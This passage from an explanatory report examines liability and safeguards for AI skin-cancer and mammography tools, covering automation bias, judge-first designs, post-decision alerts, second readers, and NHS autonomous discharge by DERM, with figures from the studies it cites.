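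Manufacturers have a serious argument against being held liable for missed cancers. The probe measures one spot on the skin, and only the doctor sees the whole patient and can ask whether a mole has changed, check for others like it and find out whether the patient will return. The doctor also makes the final decision. If manufacturers had to pay for every missed cancer, they might set their devices to flag nearly everything, or stop selling products that find more cancers than doctors do alone.

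This reply is strongest when the examination gave a clear reason to refer and the doctor ignored it. A family doctor has more control than Elish's operators, because the doctor usually has time to think and nothing prevents a referral. But the doctor can't check the reading behind a "Monitor" result. The manufacturer chose the threshold and the wording on the screen, and it has seen far more of the device's errors than any one doctor will. It is reasonable to hold the doctor responsible for the examination and the manufacturer for how the result is presented.

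The law can in principle divide responsibility this way. Berlin and Homer cite Ohio decisions under which one party's negligence does not excuse another's if both contributed to the injury. Those decisions were about allocating fault in general. A patient would still have to prove that the manufacturer had done something wrong and overcome any federal bar on the claim.

### How jurors might judge the doctor

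Few cases about diagnostic AI have reached a jury, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient then came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not similarly favour rejecting the advice.

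The experiment concerned treatment, so it applies only loosely to a mole scan. A doctor who waits because of a "Monitor" result may have a poor defence if jurors regard referral as standard care for a worrying mole, but the result could help the doctor if they regard a few months of observation as normal.

A later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too.

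If real juries reason in this way, a doctor takes a greater legal risk by ignoring a correct "Investigate Further" than by accepting a wrong "Monitor". That would encourage doctors to act on positive results, which many currently fail to do, but give them less reason to resist negative ones. Fear of a lawsuit could still lead a doctor to refer the man with the worrying mole, since an unnecessary referral is unlikely to end in court.

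## What protects patients better than a warning, and at what cost?

Like a warning, fear of a lawsuit protects the patient only if the doctor thinks of it while looking at the mole. Clinics and manufacturers can instead change when the doctor sees the result, what the screen shows, or what happens to patients after a negative result. Some English hospitals have gone further and let software discharge patients without a clinician checking its decision.

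### Recording a judgement first

The easiest change is to have the doctor record a decision before the device displays anything. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight had to enter provisional answers first and could then revise them.

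The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI slightly less often (89% of findings against 91%, p = 0.04). The difference came mainly from findings the AI flagged, where 65% of their answers agreed with it, compared with 71% in the other group. When the AI did not flag a finding, the two groups reported it about equally often (8% and 7%), so the experiment provides little evidence that judging first protects against false negatives.

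Once they had recorded their answers, though, the radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560, and only 18 of those changes withdrew a finding that the AI had not flagged. They had initially reported roughly 770 such findings, so they withdrew about 2% of them. The dermatologists in Küper's experiment and the family doctors in Micocci's also recorded an answer first, but the dermatologists gave up 14% of their correct judgements and the family doctors more than half. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the radiologists' 770 findings weren't really there. But they suggest that writing down an answer helps people who are already confident in it, which many family doctors are not when they look at a mole.

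Judging first did not take longer (a median of 139 seconds per X-ray, against 152), though times varied too much to rule out a modest delay. But radiologists who judged first resisted the AI when it was right as well as when it was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly differed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. That would be a serious drawback in family practice, where doctors get second opinions through referrals.

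Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, such as making them wait for it. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. When the AI identified the wrong ingredient, 8% of answers were right if participants saw its suggestion with an explanation, and 27% if the design made them think first. Without any AI, 49% were right. Making people think therefore recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. It made no significant difference to performance across all the meals, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most.

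### Making the first judgement binding

A clinic could go further and forbid the doctor to cancel a referral because of the device's result. The doctor would decide first, refer any lesion above a set level of suspicion, and scan only the rest. Nevisense's label has a similar rule, but it depends on the dermatologist to follow it. Software could enforce the rule by requiring the doctor to enter the decision before each scan and blocking the scan if the lesion was marked for referral.

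As calculated for the "either" rule, this rule would lead to about 16 needless referrals for each extra cancer found and would avoid few referrals. A doctor who is curious about the reading could also get round the rule by recording less suspicion than they feel. No trial seems to have tested such a rule with a skin device.

### Changing what the screen shows

One advantage of "Monitor" over MelaFind's "NEGATIVE" is that it names an action for the doctor to take. It is not known whether doctors respond differently to the two words, and a doctor can "monitor" a mole by doing nothing until the patient comes back.

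Grading negative results would show how close a lesion came to being flagged. DermaSensor already scores positive results, and 61% of lesions with the top score were cancers. But the main study's ten missed cancers are too few to extend the scale reliably to negative results, which the device labels "Monitor". Doctors would probably also refer more lesions just below the cut-off.

More detail from the AI can also mislead. DERM, an AI system made by the British company Skin Analytics, gives each lesion a suspected diagnosis. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) compared these diagnoses with pathology for 318 biopsied lesions at a hospital trust in north-west England. DERM gave the exact diagnosis for 28.6% of them and dermatologists for 61.6%. DERM's low figure is partly due to its design, because it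 reports the more serious diagnosis when a lesion has features of two. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign", so that a wrong diagnosis doesn't influence the dermatologist, but they did not test this.

A manufacturer could also display the share of negative results that are wrong. Vicente and Matute's experiment gives this idea some support. But an average figure would be too reassuring for the 58-year-old man, because his mole worried his doctor more than the average lesion does. The device could instead prompt the doctor to estimate the risk and then display a figure adjusted for that estimate. This would make the doctor judge first, but nobody appears to have tried this design.

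Removing the negative result altogether is hard, because a doctor who scans a mole and sees a blank screen will take it as an all-clear. FDA feared that hospital staff were doing much the same with stroke software. A blank screen is safer if the doctor has already made a decision and the device displays a result only when it conflicts with that decision.

### An alert after the decision

German breast screening has used an alert of this kind. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and either could use software from Vara, a company that employed some of the study's authors. If a radiologist has read a mammogram as normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, an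 alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women. The alert appeared for 2,233 of them, and radiologists changed their assessment for 1,077. Of those 1,077 women, 204 had breast cancer, or about one for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some. It is not yet known how many of the women whose alerts radiologists rejected also had cancer.

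Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on the mammograms that the software rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds on those it left unclassified. Women in the software group had about 8% more biopsies than the other women, but the confidence interval (−0.4% to 17.6%) includes zero. Radiologists were no more likely to call women in the software group back for more tests.

The larger concern is overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Of the 204 cancers found after an alert, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that do not always become invasive. Across the study, radiologists found one more cancer per 1,000 women with the software than without it, and ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for 0.6 of that increase. The rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. PRAIM was also not randomised. Radiologists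 chose when to use the software, and the researchers had to adjust their analysis for this.

The alert corrects the radiologist's misses but not the software's. PRAIM has some evidence on the software's misses, because the software labels mammograms it rates as clearly unsuspicious "normal" before anyone reads them. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms with this label in the software group. In the comparison group, where radiologists read without the software's display, they found 25 among the 107,164 mammograms that the software had also classified as normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the software group.

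Automation bias could explain the missing 16 cancers, since radiologists read the "normal" mammograms in a median of only 16 seconds. So could chance, or the way radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the software. Even if automation bias caused the whole shortfall, those 16 cancers would be far fewer than the 204 found after an alert.

An alert like this would need a different setting on a skin device. If DermaSensor had given an alert in DERM-SUCCESS only when a physician thought a lesion was harmless and its result was positive, it would have given about 618 alerts and found 36 more cancers, assuming the device's errors were independent of the physicians'. That is about 17 alerts for each additional cancer, and more than three-quarters of the lesions the physicians thought were harmless would have triggered an alert. Doctors would probably start to ignore the alerts. The manufacturer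 could limit them to high scores, but the device would then find fewer cancers.

### Chat models and photographs of moles

People can now photograph a mole and ask a general-purpose chat model about it. When they do, no doctor is involved who might suspect cancer despite a false negative, and the only caution they get is in the model's answer.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted how often AI models' answers include a disclaimer. They gave models released from 2023 to 2025 the same 500 skin photographs, half of them of malignant lesions, with the question "What does this image of my skin mean?"

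| Model | Released | Answers on skin photographs with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 11.8% |
| Grok Beta | 2023 | 3.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2024 | 33.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 26.0% |

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with a disclaimer across skin photographs, mammograms and chest X-rays fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models, because Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer in at least a quarter of its answers on each kind of image. But three of the four 2025 models almost never included one for skin photographs.

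The count covers only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional. It excludes advice to see a doctor, which is more useful to someone with a melanoma, so a model could tell every user to see a dermatologist and still score zero. The study also tested the models through programming interfaces, where answers may differ from those in the consumer apps. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, and no similar count seems to exist for those of 2026.

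Newer evidence on apps made specifically for checking skin is discouraging. International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* describes a test of ten such apps on photographs of 193 lesions with known pathology. The apps flagged between 42% and 96% of the cancers and precancerous lesions, and one missed all 20 melanomas. Two apps met the researchers' target of flagging 90%, but only by flagging nearly every photograph. A disclaimer would do little to protect someone whose app has missed a melanoma.

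### Checking patients after a negative result

A clinic can also assume that some negative results will be wrong and look for them. The simplest way is to book another examination when the device shows "Monitor". For lesions like those in DERM-SUCCESS, this would take about 29 visits for each missed cancer, and the doctor would still have to recognise the cancer the second time. Treatment would also start later than if the doctor had referred the patient at once.

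Telling patients to come back if the mole changes costs much less but protects them less reliably. The patient in Berlin and Homer's lawsuit came back after a year, although her doctor said he had advised three months. A booked appointment at least lets the clinic notice when a patient doesn't turn up.

A second reader finds missed cancers sooner. At the trust that Earnshaw and colleagues studied, a dermatologist reviewed the images of every patient whom DERM would have discharged. DERM had produced a diagnosis for 311 of these patients. The reviewers discharged 231 of them and sent 80 to a clinic, where 35 had biopsies. Four had cancers that DERM had classified as benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas.

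Finding each of those cancers therefore took 78 reviews, 20 clinic appointments and about nine biopsies. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) gives the price of the company's own second reader as £17 a case, so at that price the reviews alone would cost about £1,300 per cancer. Review raises sensitivity modestly, from 95% to about 98%, according to an estimate NICE reports.

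The reviewers at this trust overruled about a quarter of the software's negative results, and second readers at two other trusts overruled 40% to 50%. These rates are reassuring about automation bias among dermatologists, but they also mean that second reading takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

Auditing negative results protects later patients, not the one whose cancer the device missed. Breast screening programmes can do this because they record interval cancers, which appear between screenings. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up and found that Google's software flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect care and found that its cut-off needed recalibrating for the new data.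 A doctor reading one mammogram at a time would be unlikely to notice this.

A family practice could run a smaller audit by comparing past "Monitor" results, which DermaSensor stores in an online portal, with later pathology reports. This would mostly take staff time, but a single practice would see too few melanomas to learn much without pooling its data with others.

### Discharge without a clinician

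DERM makes some negative decisions without a clinician. In England, a family doctor refers the patient urgently for suspected skin cancer. Trained staff then photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM classifies it. If the result is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and gets a letter. Otherwise, a National Health Service (NHS) dermatologist reviews the images.

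NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used the software. The final guidance of May 2025 allows its use for three years while hospitals and the company collect more evidence. A clinician must review the results of patients with black or brown skin, and hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

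NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients must give informed consent, and that a hospital should consider starting with a second reader and moving to autonomous use once it has "local confidence". But a few months of reviews can't give a hospital much confidence. Four cancers in 311 cases is a miss rate of 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 3.3%. This estimate excludes any cancers among the 231 patients whom the reviewer also discharged.

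NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do. In one study its sensitivity was 96.0%, against 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patient in person, and in another it was 94.0%, against 97.0% for dermatologists working from images. Neither study formally tested whether the methods were equivalent. DERM's specificity was much lower, at 45.0% against 77.4% for dermatologists seeing patients in person, so it refers many harmless lesions.

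Skin Analytics (2026) claims that DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out skin cancer. The figure is plausible, but it is high largely because only 6% of urgent skin referrals in the UK turn out to be cancer. Discharging patients at random would be right 94% of the time. With a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 42%, DERM would miss about 2 of the 60 cancers in 1,000 referrals and correctly clear about 395 patients without cancer, so about 99.5% of the patients it cleared would not have cancer.

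That leaves a 0.5% chance of cancer after an average discharge, well below the 3% at which NICE recommends urgent referral and the 3.4% average for DermaSensor's "Monitor" result. The case for acting on a negative result is therefore stronger for DERM than for DermaSensor. Even so, if DERM discharged 30% of England's 650,000 urgent referrals a year, and 0.5% of those discharges were wrong, nearly 1,000 people with skin cancer would leave the urgent pathway each year, though dermatologists would miss some of these cancers too.

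The main benefit of autonomous software is that it saves specialists' time. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) summarises a study of 8,391 patients at two hospitals, where DERM-type software discharged 31% of patients at one and 25% at the other, after exclusions. Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% when dermatologists saw everyone in person, and the researchers estimated that clinicians saved 2,851 hours. False negatives were "rare", and the researchers found no harm during the available follow-up. Routine follow-up fell to 12% of patients, from 27% when dermatologists reviewed images, so there were fewer chances to discover a false negative.

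The British Association of Dermatologists wants no patient discharged without some input from a dermatologist until there is more evidence, according to The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*. Earnshaw and colleagues also say that removing human review may be premature. Patients in NICE's evidence generally accepted the software, but many wanted to see a dermatologist as well. An in-person examination can also reveal a cancer elsewhere on the body that nobody photographed, though NICE's experts said dermatologists rarely have time for a full check.

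Removing the second reader also removes a way to find cancers that DERM missed. Skin Analytics explains in its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) that its sensitivity figures come from cases in which a dermatologist overturned a discharge. This method already overlooks cancers that both DERM and the dermatologist cleared. Once DERM discharges patients alone, hospitals will need another way to find the cancers it misses, such as matching discharged patients with later cancer diagnoses. This is becoming urgent because DERM is due to start at all 18 NHS trusts in South East England from autumn 2026.

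Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June that DERM Zero, a version of its software for an ordinary smartphone, can assess lesions in pharmacies and family practices without a clinician's review. The company says harmless lesions are "definitively marked as such", a stronger assurance than DermaSensor's "Monitor". NICE's assessment covers only patients whom a family doctor has already referred, so it does not apply to this use.

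### Which safeguards still work if the doctor forgets the warning?

A label's instruction fails if the doctor forgets it. The table compares the alternatives on this point, using the estimates above.

| Safeguard | Does it work if the doctor forgets the warning? | What it relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgement first | Partly | The doctor standing by the first answer | Correct results also have less influence |
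| Binding rule for suspicious lesions | Yes, if software enforces it | An honest first judgement | About 16 needless referrals per extra cancer |
| New wording or an error rate on screen | Partly, because it reminds the doctor | The doctor reading it and acting on it | Possibly more referrals |
| Alert after the decision | Yes, but it catches the doctor's misses | The doctor accepting the alert | Reading time and overdiagnosis |
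| Booked re-examination | Yes | The patient attending | About 29 visits per missed cancer, and a delay |
| Second reader | Yes | A specialist's judgement | About £1,300 in reviews and 20 appointments per cancer |
| Discharge without a clinician | Yes, as no clinician decides | The software's accuracy and the patient's vigilance | About 1 in 200 discharged patients has cancer |

Software can enforce some of these safeguards so that nobody has to remember them. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* explains that DERM can send patients with the darkest skin types to a clinician when it would otherwise discharge them. This affects only 2% to 4% of patients, so it adds little work for clinicians. DermaSensor's label includes similar advice for pigmented lesions on darker skin, but the doctor has to remember it.

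Autonomous discharge still comes with a warning. The letter advises patients to keep watching the lesion and to seek help if it changes or worries them. If DERM has missed a melanoma, the patient has to remember this advice, notice the change and persuade a family doctor to refer them again. That doctor will know that the software classified the lesion as benign.
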